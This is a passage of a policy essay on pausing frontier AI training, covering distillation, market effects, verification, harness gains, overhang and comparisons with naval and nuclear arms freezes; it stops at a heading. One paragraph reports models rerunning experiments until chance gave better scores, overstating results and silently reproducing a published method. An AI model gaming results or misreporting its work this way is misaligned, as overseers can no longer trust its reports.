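They may owe some of that speed to American models. Developers can train a model on answers from a stronger one, a method called distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes an early example from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's models. The practice has since grown much larger. Anthropic said in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The News International's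 *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

People disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters, in an investigation carried by AsiaOne, that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, including better engineering and data. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that distilled answers mostly give a model its start and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning. Beren's company, Zyphra, also distils other developers' models.

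Under a training-only pause, these rivals could keep learning from the paused models for a while, since those models would still be answering questions. They would run out of things to learn only as they caught up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* makes the related point that training on a rival's output mainly helps a developer catch up, and only its own innovations give it a chance to overtake. So the loss of new American models would slow Chinese developers mostly after they had caught up.

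Two recent estimates give some idea of how much Chinese labs would slow. DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that their lag would grow from three to six months to about nine if they lost distillation completely. If the lag took a year to grow that much, DeepSeek would be moving at a little over 60% of the frontier's speed. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double, from six months to 12 or more, if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release were as big a step as before, Moonshot would be moving at about half its current speed.

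The table applies these speeds to the two-year US-only pause, starting from a six-month American lead.

| Chinese developers' speed | Draw level after | Lead at the end of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed throughout | 6 months | 18 months |
| Full speed until level, then half | 6 months | 9 months |
| Half speed throughout | 12 months | 6 months |

If Chinese developers ran out of new models to copy, they would still catch up just as soon, but the lead they went on to build would be half as large. To make them catch up later, the United States would have to slow them from the start by blocking distillation from existing models and restricting chips. Even then, a nine-month American lead over rivals moving at half speed would be gone after 18 months, halfway through the pause.

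These figures could be too pessimistic for the United States. If American progress has sped up recently, a developer still moving at the older speed would need more than six months to match the last six months of it. American companies could also recover some ground after a pause by learning from Chinese models. According to Sequoia Capital, the American developer Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model. But Chinese companies might stop publishing their weights once they were ahead.

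A company that paused alone would have far less time. Its closest competitors are other American developers, which have plenty of chips and may be only weeks behind. Blocking rivals from distilling its models wouldn't help it much. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta when OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out.

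### How a partial pause could damage existing services

Competition can turn a pause on training into a loss for services that the pause was supposed to leave alone.

Chinese models may win customers on price before they match American models on quality. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how businesses use AI, said that Chinese models such as GLM 5.2 and Kimi 2.7 handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks "reasonably well", at a fifth of the cost of American ones (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). If a business spends $100 on an American model, every task costs the same, and it moves that 75% to a Chinese model, it will pay the American company $25 and spend $15 on the Chinese model, saving 60%. If Chinese models improve enough during a pause to handle 90% of the tasks, and the business moves those too, the American company will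 get only $10.

The American company could cut its prices to keep the work. But by the earlier estimates, serving customers costs Anthropic between 20% and 29% of its revenue. If the company charged a fifth of today's price, it would have almost nothing left after paying for the chips.

Much of the cost of maintaining a model stays the same however many people use it. Engineers need about as long to repair a safeguard for one million customers as for ten million. Suppose a company has $10 billion a year left after serving its customers and spends $2 billion of that on maintenance (both figures are invented). If the $10 billion falls to $2.5 billion, maintenance takes 80% of it. The company might be tempted to repair its models less often or retire the less popular ones. Its remaining customers could then lose a service even though no rule required the company to end it.

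Chinese models are already cheap and good enough for much of this work, yet Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47% in the third quarter. Customers stay partly because switching means testing a new model and rebuilding software around it. They also stay for quality on the hardest tasks, an advantage an American company would keep for the first months of a pause.

Security concerns also deter some buyers. In 2025 NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, warned about security weaknesses and censorship in DeepSeek's models. The security concerns may be easing, since no publicly known attack hijacked GLM-5.2 while it worked as an agent in CAISI's tests, though the best American models held out longer against attacks designed for each model. A government could also ban the use of Chinese models during a US-only pause. That would protect paused companies' sales at home, but not in countries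 without a ban.

Customers who did switch might end up with weaker safeguards. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tests that asked it to build working attacks on software, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals. A US-only pause could therefore move users from models that companies monitor to unmonitored ones.

Chips are the strongest limit on rivals. The United States has about 74% of the world's computing capacity, according to a White House report that Osmonbekov cites. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* that Chinese companies have got around export controls by renting Nvidia chips abroad, and that these chips were decisive for developing Kimi K3. Since November 19, suppliers have needed an American licence to ship chips to a foreign data centre that offers Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s. That many chips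 running for a year at about a third of their peak speed could perform roughly 8 × 10^24 operations, which is twice the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 but below even the limit that PauseAI based on GPT-4. Moonshot has already cancelled a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia.

If the rule works, Chinese developers would be closer to the table's last row than its first. But Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that they had adapted to earlier shortages by cutting part of the calculation inside their models about tenfold.

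### What Washington and Beijing want

Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead, and thinks coordination could achieve this. Anthropic has long supported the chip controls that would make such a slowdown easier. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant factor the United States can control.

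President Trump rejected a slowdown in September because China would catch up, and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Some people who take the risks seriously also doubt that a one-sided slowdown would last. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will too. Gil Luria made a similar point to Roytburg, saying that either everyone slows or everyone races.

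Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, accused supporters of the September proposals of fearmongering, and Beijing said the calls came from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's essay had warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, so Beijing had reason to see the plan as a way to keep China behind. The Fudan analysis also suggests a commercial motive. It notes that Anthropic published its June proposal three days after filing confidentially to sell shares, and argues that a pause would make it harder for new companies to compete.

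Neither complaint rules out limits that apply equally to both countries, and the two governments have begun to discuss some. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents after a summit in September. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, but neither proposed to stop training. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should stay under human control.

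Chinese officials might accept a worldwide pause even though it would keep China in second place. If they expect chip controls to widen the gap, they might prefer staying six months behind to being nine months behind next year. By the same logic, American officials have less reason to stop while their controls seem to be working.

### What inspectors would have to prove

To stop, either government would need good evidence that the other had stopped too. The Fudan analysis argues that they probably couldn't get it, because companies can train secretly in private data centres, outsiders can't easily detect better algorithms, and there is no independent body or agreed standard for checking.

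Large data centres are hard to hide. At OpenAI's ratio of power to chips, a secret programme as big as OpenAI's research in 2025 would use about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A Chinese programme might need much less, because developers there have achieved a lot with fewer chips. Inspectors would therefore have to account for both buildings and chips, including smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and chips that companies rent abroad.

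They would also have to show what the known chips were doing, which is harder because RL can look like ordinary work serving customers. Amodei's embedded evaluators could help, since they would see a company's plans and training systems and could question its staff. But he has in mind groups such as METR, an American non-profit, and Beijing might not trust their reports on OpenAI or let them into Z.ai. American military work is another obstacle, because China would want to know that nobody was training a model on the Pentagon's classified networks.

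China would also have reason to insist on faster and more intrusive inspections than the United States needs, and they would take place in the United States, which has most of the world's chips. Suppose the United States has a six-month lead and inspectors take three months to discover secret training. If China cheats at full speed, it cuts the lead to three months, and the United States still has time to respond. If the United States cheats, its lead grows to nine months, and China has no lead to fall back on.

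## Account for what keeps growing while training is stopped

Even if inspectors proved that nobody was training models, AI could still do more work each month. A model's weights only partly determine how much work it does, and companies would still be free to improve the other factors during a pause.

### Improvement without new weights

The software around a model, called its harness, supplies instructions and tools, stores notes between steps and controls what happens after each answer. In a programming agent, for example, it controls which files the model is given and whether the model can run its code before submitting it. Changing the harness doesn't change the model's weights, so even a broad pause on training would allow it.

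*Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison by Starace in which the same model's score on a set of assistant tasks differed by up to 28 percentage points depending on the harness. Software can do much of the work of improving harnesses. *AutoSaddler* (2026) describes a program that studies records of an agent's past attempts and rewrites its harness. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the model itself looks at groups of its own failures and proposes small edits. In *BOXBOX* (2026), the agent revises its harness in the middle of a four-hour job.

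Companies can also let a model work for longer. *Odysseys* (2026) doubled the number of steps that Claude Opus 4.6 could take on hard web-browsing tasks, and *OpenRUA* (2026) set GPT-6 Astra to reason more while it controlled a robot. The table shows what each change achieved with the weights fixed.

| Change | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten harness (*AutoSaddler*) | Assistant tasks | 53% | 62% |
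| Rewritten harness (*AutoSaddler*) | Command-line work | 40% | 50% |
| Harness revised during the job (*BOXBOX*) | Making software faster | 1.44 times | 1.70 times |
| Twice as many steps (*Odysseys*) | Web browsing | 44.5% | 76.5% |
| More reasoning (*OpenRUA*) | Controlling a robot | 62.5% | 69.0% |

Running several copies of a model helps less reliably. *Infrathon* (2026) compared one long run with the best of two or four shorter runs that shared the same total time. The long run gave the better result in nine of 12 comparisons, though Claude did better with several short runs on some of the smaller tasks. Those copies worked separately, whereas Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, describes an "ultra mode" that delegates work. Finding the best arrangement for each job takes time, and customers could spend much of a pause doing it.

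These gains have limits. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) points out that engineers often tune a harness on the same kind of tasks they then use to measure it, which makes general improvement hard to distinguish from practice for the test. *AutoSaddler*'s nine-point gain on assistant tasks shrank to 5.9 points when the program learned from a different set of situations. In *BOXBOX*, a harness tuned beforehand did worse than an untuned one. When Epoch AI gave agents an experienced player's full advice on a card game, the agents completed only two to 3.5 more of its 21 objectives and stayed far below an expert.

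Extra computing also brings diminishing returns. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) found that each further point of accuracy on long office tasks takes disproportionately more tokens, roughly ten times as many towards the top. In *Odysseys*, at least 14% of tasks failed for reasons that more steps would not fix. Sometimes the agent collected all the information but never wrote the document the user had asked for.

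In a long pause, it matters whether a better harness gives a model new abilities or only makes it succeed more reliably. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) sets up a test of this that gives a model repeated attempts at each task with its old harness and its new one. If the model eventually solves the same tasks with the old harness, it already had the ability. Gains in reliability alone would eventually stop, because the weights limit what the model can do.

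Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made the general case before most of these agents existed. They reviewed 14 techniques and translated each gain into training compute. If a model trained with compute *C* performs as well with the technique as a model trained with *C′* does without it, the compute-equivalent gain is

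*C′* / *C*

Most techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown fourfold a year. If training compute would otherwise grow at that rate, a gain of 5 equals about 14 months of growth and a gain of 20 equals about 26 months. But each gain applies to particular tests, whereas more training improves a model at almost everything.

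A middle pause would also forbid some of the techniques. Teaching a model to use a web browser required fine-tuning, though only about 0.01% as much compute as the original training. Showing a model a few solved examples required no training. Asking it to think step by step didn't either, but companies now train models to do this, so today's users already have that gain.

### How much benefit is left in today's models

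Better harnesses mostly help people who already use AI. More of the growth would probably come from people who don't yet use it, or use it for very little.

Adoption can be quick where individuals can decide for themselves how they work. Epoch AI found that 4% of new mathematics preprints (papers posted before journals review them) acknowledged using AI in April 2026, and 25% did in August. In biology the share was 17%. New models account for some of the rise in mathematics, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 both appeared in June. But three-quarters of the August mathematics papers mentioned no AI, so use could in principle quadruple without another model. Quadrupling is the upper limit, because some mathematicians won't want help and others already use AI without saying so.

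Firms move more slowly because they have to rearrange work. Suppose a bank takes ten days to process a loan application, with two days of work and eight of waiting between departments. A model that halves the work saves the customer one day. If the bank then lets one employee with the model handle the whole application, most of the waiting goes too, but this requires new job descriptions, new controls and perhaps a regulator's consent. Similarly, factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until they rebuilt their production floors around the motors, which took decades.

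In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged them by the standards they would apply to a person. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. Hong and colleagues also note that AI's economic effect seems to grow more slowly than its benchmark scores, which fits the Federal Reserve staff's finding of little effect on productivity so far.

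One explanation is that firms haven't yet reorganised, in which case most of the benefit of today's models is still to come. Another is that the missing 35% takes up most of a person's day, because somebody has to find out which parts are wrong. If so, the benefit won't come until there are better models.

A rough calculation suggests why the first explanation matters so much for a pause. Suppose a model does 65% of each task and checking it takes 20% of the time the task used to take, so the firm saves 45%. (The checking times and the shares of work here are invented.)

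| | Model used for a fifth of the firm's work | Model used for three-fifths |
|---|---|---|
| Today's model saves | 9% | 27% |
| A better model saves | 13% | 39% |

The better model does 80% of each task, and checking its work takes 15%. A firm that starts in the top left gains far more by using today's model for more of its work than by upgrading where it already uses one. Under a pause, it would save 27% instead of 39%, which is still triple what it saves at the start.

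This is the strongest reply to the view that a pause ends growth. A pause might speed up reorganisation for a while, since managers could redesign a department around a model without expecting a replacement next quarter. I think growth from current models would easily continue through the six-month pause and probably through most of a two-year one. Nobody has good enough data on firms to say the same of an open-ended pause. Firms would eventually finish the easy reorganising, and the remaining tasks would need a model that doesn't exist.

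### Why a later shutdown gets harder

The same growth makes people more dependent. *S*, the monthly value of having a service rather than doing without it, rises when people give the model more work and when they become worse at managing without it.

For example, suppose an insurer's model does $100,000 of work a month, and the staff could do $60,000 of it by hand if the model disappeared. *S* is then $40,000. Two years into a pause, the insurer gives the model $150,000 of work a month, and so many experienced people have left that the remaining staff could do only $30,000 of it. *S* has tripled to $120,000, even though the model's weights are the same.

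People are also increasingly entrusting AI agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A pause would add to this by freeing chips, which would make services cheaper and more plentiful. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes deliberately moving compute out of capability research. In its illustration, the share of a company's compute that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%.

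A government that chose a training-only pause because a shutdown looked too disruptive would therefore find a shutdown more disruptive later. It might also be more likely to need one. Davidson and colleagues warned that later enhancements could unlock dangerous abilities in a model that had seemed safe in its developer's tests. They suggested a safety buffer, with protective measures starting below the level of ability known to be dangerous. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that tests with a fixed budget can miss abilities that appear only when a model gets more computing per task. So a model could pass every test when a pause began and, after two years of better harnesses, become the kind of model that Scher and colleagues say would force governments to control inference as well.

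A pause could reduce dependence if, among other conditions, employers believe it will last. A law firm that expects next year's model to do all its research has little reason to train junior lawyers. If it expects to use today's model for the next five years, it has to keep training some lawyers who can catch the model's mistakes. A pause with an early end date would not have this effect.

Regulators could also require firms to practise working without AI. Say *S* is 100 a month and a hospital switches its model off for one working day in 20. It loses 60 a year by doing so. If the practice halves the loss from a six-month shutdown, from 600 to 300, it is worthwhile for the hospital only when the yearly chance of a shutdown is above 20%. Few hospitals would put the chance that high, so most would skip the practice unless they had to do it. A regulator might still want it, because patients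 bear much of the loss and the hospital doesn't count their share.

### Progress that builds up for the day training resumes

People who debate pauses call the progress that a pause stores up *overhang*. While training is stopped, chip makers keep making chips, researchers keep having ideas, and customers' use of existing models produces records that could become training data. When the pause ends, developers could use all of it at once.

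The chips are easiest to estimate. In the earlier fleet example, a pause freed a fifth of the world's compute, and customers' use kept growing 2.6-fold a year. After two years, the fleet was 5.4 times its original size, compared with 6.8 times without a pause. If use grew only 1.5-fold a year, the fleet would be 1.8 times its original size after the pause. So the more the use of existing services grows during a pause, the more compute will be available when it ends.

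*AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a sudden jump is more dangerous than steady progress, because people have less time to evaluate a system, work out how to improve it and intervene. Customers, though, would welcome a jump. *Cruxes for overhang* discusses whether a developer that resumes training continues at its old rate or catches up to where it would have been, and puts the answer "somewhere in the middle". The more an overhang lets the developer catch up, the less users lose in the long run, but the less safe the pause becomes.

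*Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that the jump after a pause would not be sharp, because a pause holds back several inputs together and each of them is a bottleneck. A commenter on the same post replied that three new generations of graphics chips, each four times as good as the last, would give 64 times as much compute for the same money after a three-year pause. Nvidia has usually taken about two years per generation, so three in three years is too fast, but even one would make a considerable difference.

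*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (Heninger, 2023) answers "No", though the discussion under the post includes land speed records and perhaps the US Navy between the world wars as partial examples. The lack of clear examples is mildly reassuring, but few of the technologies considered had an input that kept growing as fast as AI chips do.

A better reply is that the chips accumulated during the pause would already be in use. In the fleet example, customers are using all of them by the end of the first year. A developer that wanted an enormous training run would have to take chips from paying customers or wait for new ones. Governments could also end the pause in steps. If the largest permitted run doubled every three months, developers would need about seven months to use a 5.4-fold increase in compute, and inspectors could stop the process if a new model looked dangerous.

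### Would the paused models do the research themselves?

Better training methods are harder to count than chips. They could accumulate faster than they used to, because all three scopes let companies keep using their models internally, including finished models they have never released.

There is good evidence that such models already speed up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers 11 weeks of work, using internal data and staff interviews. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) cautions that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, and rests largely on tasks with clear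 answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

But helping researchers is much easier than replacing them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one people had recently published. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had never seen the human method, and each got 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and seems to have been copied from older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results.

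Newer models did better but still fell short, even though the paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published method without mentioning it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar weakness in two case studies, where agents made progress when a program could check success but failed on open-ended questions. During a pause, then, new methods would depend on how many human researchers stayed in their jobs.

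They would also depend on experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and compute for experiments matter equally:

speed of research = √(labour × compute)

With compute fixed, doubling the speed of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025, while the models improve only about twice as fast, and this relationship helps explain the gap. It also means that progress stops without experiments, however clever the researchers' AI assistants are.

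*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a similar formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to expand its research compute as AI made researchers more productive, and that counting this expansion reduces AI's share of the acceleration to under half. The table applies the formula to a two-year pause in which labour stays the same and only some compute remains for experiments.

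| Research compute still available | Speed of research | Progress stored in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48% | 12 months |
| 5% | 26% | 6 months |
| 1% | 13% | 3 months |

The lower rows are probably too high, because some methods prove useful only in large experiments. Even so, a small amount of research continuing during the pause matters. Epoch AI's 3,000 GPU-hours come to about 10^22 FLOP if the chips were H100s at full speed, and less in practice. A rule based on the size of runs would hardly affect such an experiment, and a company could describe it as maintenance or safety work. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it has other purposes, along with the internal use of models to support it.

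A pause does break the feedback that worries people most. AISI's *Technical primer* describes a loop in which better AI does more research and the research produces better AI. If nobody may train, the research can't produce newly trained models, and the models doing it improve only through their harnesses. Ideas also get harder to find. Cotra points out that AI's help must therefore keep growing just to sustain the faster pace of research, and a fixed model's help would grow slowly if at all.

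For more certainty, a government could also cap the share of compute that goes to capability research, or bar companies from using their newest models for it. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider the cap as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Larsen and Dean (2026), in a version of their proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway progress by AI that improves AI, by about a year. Under a middle pause the cap would be close to zero, so the delay should be longer, provided that auditors can tell an experiment from a repair.

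## Compare with arms freezes that left existing weapons in service

No government has stopped the training of AI models, so evidence about a long halt has to come from other technologies. Several times, countries have stopped developing a type of weapon but kept the ones they had. Such a freeze is a useful comparison for a training-only pause if the existing weapons stayed in use and somebody depended on them.

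Some well-known bans fail this test. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 made its members destroy their stocks, so it was more like a full shutdown. The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons came before any army relied on them. The battleship treaty of 1922, the missile agreement of 1972 and the American halt to nuclear tests since 1992 come closer. The same questions apply to each of these three: what stopped, what stayed in service, what upkeep the rules allowed, where the effort went instead, who cheated or left, and how the freeze ended.

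### The battleship holiday

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning ever larger battleships. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to abandon their programmes for capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). According to the treaty text at the National Library of New Zealand, none of the five could start building a new capital ship until November 12, 1931, with a few named exceptions.

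The exceptions went to countries that would otherwise have stopped at a bad moment. According to the text at San Diego State University, the United States could finish two ships already under construction if it then disposed of two older ones. Britain could build two new ships but had to give up four. Naval Gazing (2018) explains that Britain had no battleships under construction, and that the two new ones removed its disadvantage in quality. An AI developer whose best model was a month from completion when a pause began would probably ask for a similar exception.

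The older ships stayed in service, up to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Navies could rebuild them only to protect them better against aircraft and submarines, and could add no more than 3,000 tons to each ship. The upkeep rule limited both the purpose and the amount of work, and a rule for maintenance training could do the same. The upkeep rule still caused arguments, as when Britain objected to a US plan to raise the elevation of its older battleships' guns, which would have given the guns a longer range without making them bigger.

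Much of the effort moved to other ships. An article of the treaty, available from the National Library of New Zealand, capped most other warships at 10,000 tons each, but the treaty did not limit how many cruisers a country could build. Navies were soon building cruisers at the 10,000-ton limit. The United States and Japan also turned unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, which mattered more than battleships in the next war. The three largest navies had no limit on their total cruiser tonnage until the London Naval Treaty of 1930. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* shows that the 1930 treaty also extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936.

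Shipbuilders lost orders, and with them some of their skills and equipment. When Britain rearmed in the late 1930s, it could no longer make enough armour plate and had to order some from Czechoslovakia. Chip makers could have a similar problem after a long pause if they had closed production lines.

Japan had accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one because the Americans would have to shrink theirs. The head of its delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, thought this made the United States less of a threat, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and some of Japan's cruisers, like Italy's, exceeded the weight limit. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the treaty lapsed two years later. The first battleship Japan started after that, the Yamato, weighed nearly twice the 35,000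 tons the treaty had allowed for a new ship.

If China agreed to remain second in AI under a worldwide pause, it too could leave once its prospects improved. The battleship holiday shows that such an arrangement can last 15 years, but also that a government's reasons for joining may not persuade its successors.

### Launchers and warheads

The SALT I interim agreement of 1972 froze American and Soviet missile launchers for five years but left existing missiles ready for use. Neither country could build new silos for land-based intercontinental missiles, and the agreement also capped submarine launch tubes and the submarines that carried them. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes that the agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads.

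Article IV of the agreement, in the text from the Federation of American Scientists, set generous upkeep rules that let both countries modernise and replace their missiles. Neither country could make a silo "significantly" larger, which the negotiators took to mean by more than 10% to 15%. But a silo 15% wider and 15% deeper has 52% more volume. The Soviet Union later replaced many of its older missiles with a model that could carry several times as much. American critics saw this as violating the agreement's spirit, though its wording did not clearly forbid it.

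The United States put its effort into fitting several warheads to each missile and aiming them at separate targets. It was replacing 550 of its 1,000 Minuteman missiles with a version that carried three warheads. The same 1,000 silos would then hold

550 × 3 + 450 × 1 = 2,100 warheads

American briefing notes, *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), give the same total and say that the United States had no plans for more land-based launchers, so it gave up almost nothing it had wanted to build. The Soviet Union may have given up much more. It had been adding about 200 land-based missiles a year, according to *Russian Life* (2007), and another five years at that rate would have meant about 1,000 more. But the briefing notes also say that the Soviet Union may not have intended to expand its force further.

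According to *SALT Treaties*, the United States was five years ahead in missiles with multiple warheads, and the negotiators did not restrict them. The Soviet Union then developed its own, and both countries' warhead totals kept rising. The agreement counted launchers partly because satellites could photograph a silo but not see how many warheads a missile carried.

A limit on training compute has the same weakness. Giving a model a better harness is a bit like putting more warheads on a missile, because both increase capability without changing the quantity being limited.

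The two sides also disagreed about mobile land-based missiles, which neither had yet. The Soviet Union argued that a freeze should therefore not cover them. The United States wanted to ban them because they would be hard to verify, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021). The agreement left them out, and the Soviet Union deployed mobile intercontinental missiles in the 1980s. An AI treaty that covered only today's training methods could similarly leave developers free to adopt new ones.

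The agreement was due to expire in October 1977, but both governments said they would keep observing it while they negotiated a successor. The freeze on launchers mostly held, but it did little to slow the arms race.

### Keeping old warheads without testing them

The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) describes the law behind the halt, which banned underground tests after September 1996 unless another country tested first. Several countries did, so the ban no longer applies, but presidents have voluntarily continued the halt. Existing warheads stayed in service, and the United States and its allies still depend on them to deter attacks.

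Engineers used to set off a warhead underground to check that its design worked. They now rely on a programme called stockpile stewardship. They take sample warheads apart, look for signs of ageing and replace parts that have a limited life. Physicists simulate the weapons on supercomputers and compare the results with records from past tests. According to Senator Rosen's office, Brandon Williams, who now runs the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), told a Senate hearing that confidence in the stockpile was based on data from the 928 tests in Nevada.

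The laboratories have also carried out 34 subcritical experiments since the halt began. These use too little plutonium, or compress it too little, to sustain a chain reaction, but they show how the material behaves. Every year the heads of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of American nuclear forces assess whether the weapons remain safe and reliable.

The table shows how much money Congress has provided for nuclear weapons work, in billions of dollars. The first two rows come from the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Nuclear Weapons Activities* and the others from its *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

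| Fiscal year | Managing the stockpile | Research and engineering | Rebuilding production | Total, with other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 15.9 |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 5.9 | 19.1 |
| 2026 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 20.4 |
| 2027 (request) | 6.5 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 27.4 |

The 2026 row leaves out $3.9 billion that Congress provided separately, and a House committee has proposed only $22.1 billion for 2027.

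The totals greatly overstate the cost of doing without tests. More than half of the increase between 2022 and 2026 went to rebuilding factories. The research column is closer to the cost of replacing tests, but some of that research would be needed even if testing resumed. Stockpile management and research together cost $9.2 billion in 2026, or about $2.5 million for each of the roughly 3,700 warheads, but even that figure includes work on redesigned weapons.

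The money has kept a large workforce together. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* says that about 60,000 people work at the NNSA's laboratories, plants and sites. Their everyday work also keeps the country able to resume nuclear testing within 24 to 36 months of a presidential order. A 2012 study by the National Academies of Sciences found that complying with environmental and safety rules would take more of that time than technical preparation would.

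Keeping AI researchers employed on repairs and safety during a pause would likewise preserve the skills needed to restart training. But they could restart it much faster, because the chips would already be running. OpenAI restarted its large RL run within weeks.

An earlier moratorium on nuclear tests shows the danger of a quick restart. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and carried out dozens of tests within about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The three countries had no agreed way to inspect each other's preparations for testing.

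The current test halt has not stopped weapons development. The NNSA is working on seven warhead modernisation programmes. In April 2026 it told the Senate Appropriations Committee that it would "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on producing weapons. The test halt therefore only partly meets the condition that new development stopped. It most resembles a narrow AI pause, which also leaves developers other ways to make progress.

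### The test halt in 2026

In October 2025, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries (Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026)). Energy Secretary Chris Wright soon said this meant testing the other parts of a weapon without a nuclear explosion (ExchangeMonitor's *Trump* (2025)). In March 2026, the commander of American nuclear forces supported the official finding that explosive tests were unnecessary, but the State Department's top arms control official would not rule them out (Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026)). ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) noted in April that the 2027 budget request had no separate line for nuclear tests.

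The United States accuses Russia and China of secret tests in 2019 and 2020, which both countries deny. NNSA (2026) describes the alleged Chinese test as "decoupled", meaning the device exploded in a large underground chamber that muffled the shock. On September 30, the agency set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect such tests.

Data from the international monitoring system don't settle the accusation against China, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Inspectors can't visit the site at short notice either, because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which would allow this, is not in force. It has 188 signatories, but nine countries that must ratify it before it takes effect, including the United States, have not done so. In September Russia's foreign ministry called Trump's order a direct threat to the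 moratorium and recalled Putin's warning that Russia would respond to any American test (Zakharova, *Захарова выразила тревогу из-за подготовки США к ядерным испытаниям*, 2026).

As of October, no country was openly violating the treaty. The best argument for keeping the halt may be that the United States gains from it. The Congressional Research Service cites an analyst who warned that if testing resumed, Russia and China could catch up with the United States, which has carried out more tests and has better computers. A worldwide AI pause would likewise protect the leader, but only if cheating could be detected. The dispute over the 2020 explosion suggests that detection could be hard even for nuclear tests, which shake the ground.

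### What carries over to AI

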